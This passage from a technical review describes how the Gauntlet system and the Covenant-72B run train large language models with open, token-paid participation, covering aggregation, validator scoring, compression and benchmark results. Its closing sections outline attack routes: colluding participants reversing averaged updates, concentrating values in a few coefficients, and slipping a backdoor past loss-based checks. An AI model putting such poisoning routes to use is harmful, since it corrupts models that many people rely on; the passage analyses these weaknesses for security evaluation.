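Gauntlet adds protection to such methods. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens. Anyone could join without approval. Participants sent DeMo messages, and each update combined the messages from the 15 highest-scoring participants.

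The aggregation rule scales each message to length 1, averages the 15 messages, reverses the cosine transform and takes the sign of every entry. Taking the sign limits how far the model moves, but because it happens after averaging, it doesn't give each participant one vote per coordinate the way signSGD does. The scaling stops one participant from dominating the average by sending large values.

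As with norm filtering, participants can still collude using messages of ordinary length. If each honest message is mostly noise, with only 0.1 of its length along the true gradient, two colluders among the 15 are enough to reverse the average. A participant can also concentrate its message's whole length in a few coefficients, where it outweighs honest messages spread over thousands.

The rest of the protection comes from checking and payment. A validator, which is a server that has staked tokens of its own, does the following:

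- It picks five participants at random in each round, applies each one's message separately to the model, and measures how much the loss falls on random data. A rating system like those for online games turns the results into long-term rankings.
- It compares this improvement with the improvement on data that it had assigned to that participant. Someone who did the work should do better on the assigned data. Someone who copied another participant's message, or sent the same message under several names, should not.
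- It checks a larger group for late or badly formatted messages and for models that have drifted from the shared one. Each failure cuts part of the score by a quarter.

Payment rises with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score, so that running one strong participant earns more than running many weak ones.

These checks make it hard to win a place among the 15, but they don't secure every update. The validator measures the loss for only five participants per round, so at least ten of the 15 messages enter the model without that test. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour could go undetected and that one bad message could do damage before the sender's score falls. Participants also have to trust the validator with the largest stake, because it chooses the 15.

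Lidin and colleagues report that scaling the messages greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine participants in practice, but they don't say how many such participants there were or what those participants did. They describe copying and duplicate registration as threats but don't count cases. After 20,000 rounds, the model scored about the same on three standard benchmarks as one trained conventionally with AdamW. The comparison is rough because participants could process as much data as they liked.

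### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined Gauntlet with SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors and sent one message after every 30 local steps.

A participant sends the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096. Each value takes two bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072. This 146-fold reduction brings a message down to about 2 GB, six sevenths of which is positions. A shared mask would save the position bits, but participants could no longer each send their own largest values. In the SparseLoCo tests, choosing the largest values improved training, while choosing coordinates at random made it slightly worse.

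The aggregation rule is again simple, scaling contributions relative to their median length and averaging them. Gauntlet's validator selects which contributions count and gives a negative score to participants whose messages help more on random data than on their assigned data. The system keeps slightly more participants active than it needs so it can quickly replace any that drop out. Participation was still lower than planned, and the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to reach its data target.

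The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2 70B. Training with heavy compression and open participation can therefore produce a competent model, at least under whatever attacks this run faced.

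No proof shows that SparseLoCo, Gauntlet or their combination in Covenant-72B resists colluding attackers. Backdoors are a particular concern because the main check measures the loss on ordinary data. Neurotoxin barely affected accuracy on such data, and a participant who trains properly on the assigned data while adding a backdoor could lower the loss and get paid. The simulations in the Gauntlet paper cover one participant that processes twice as much data as the others and one that has fallen three rounds behind, but not this kind of attack.
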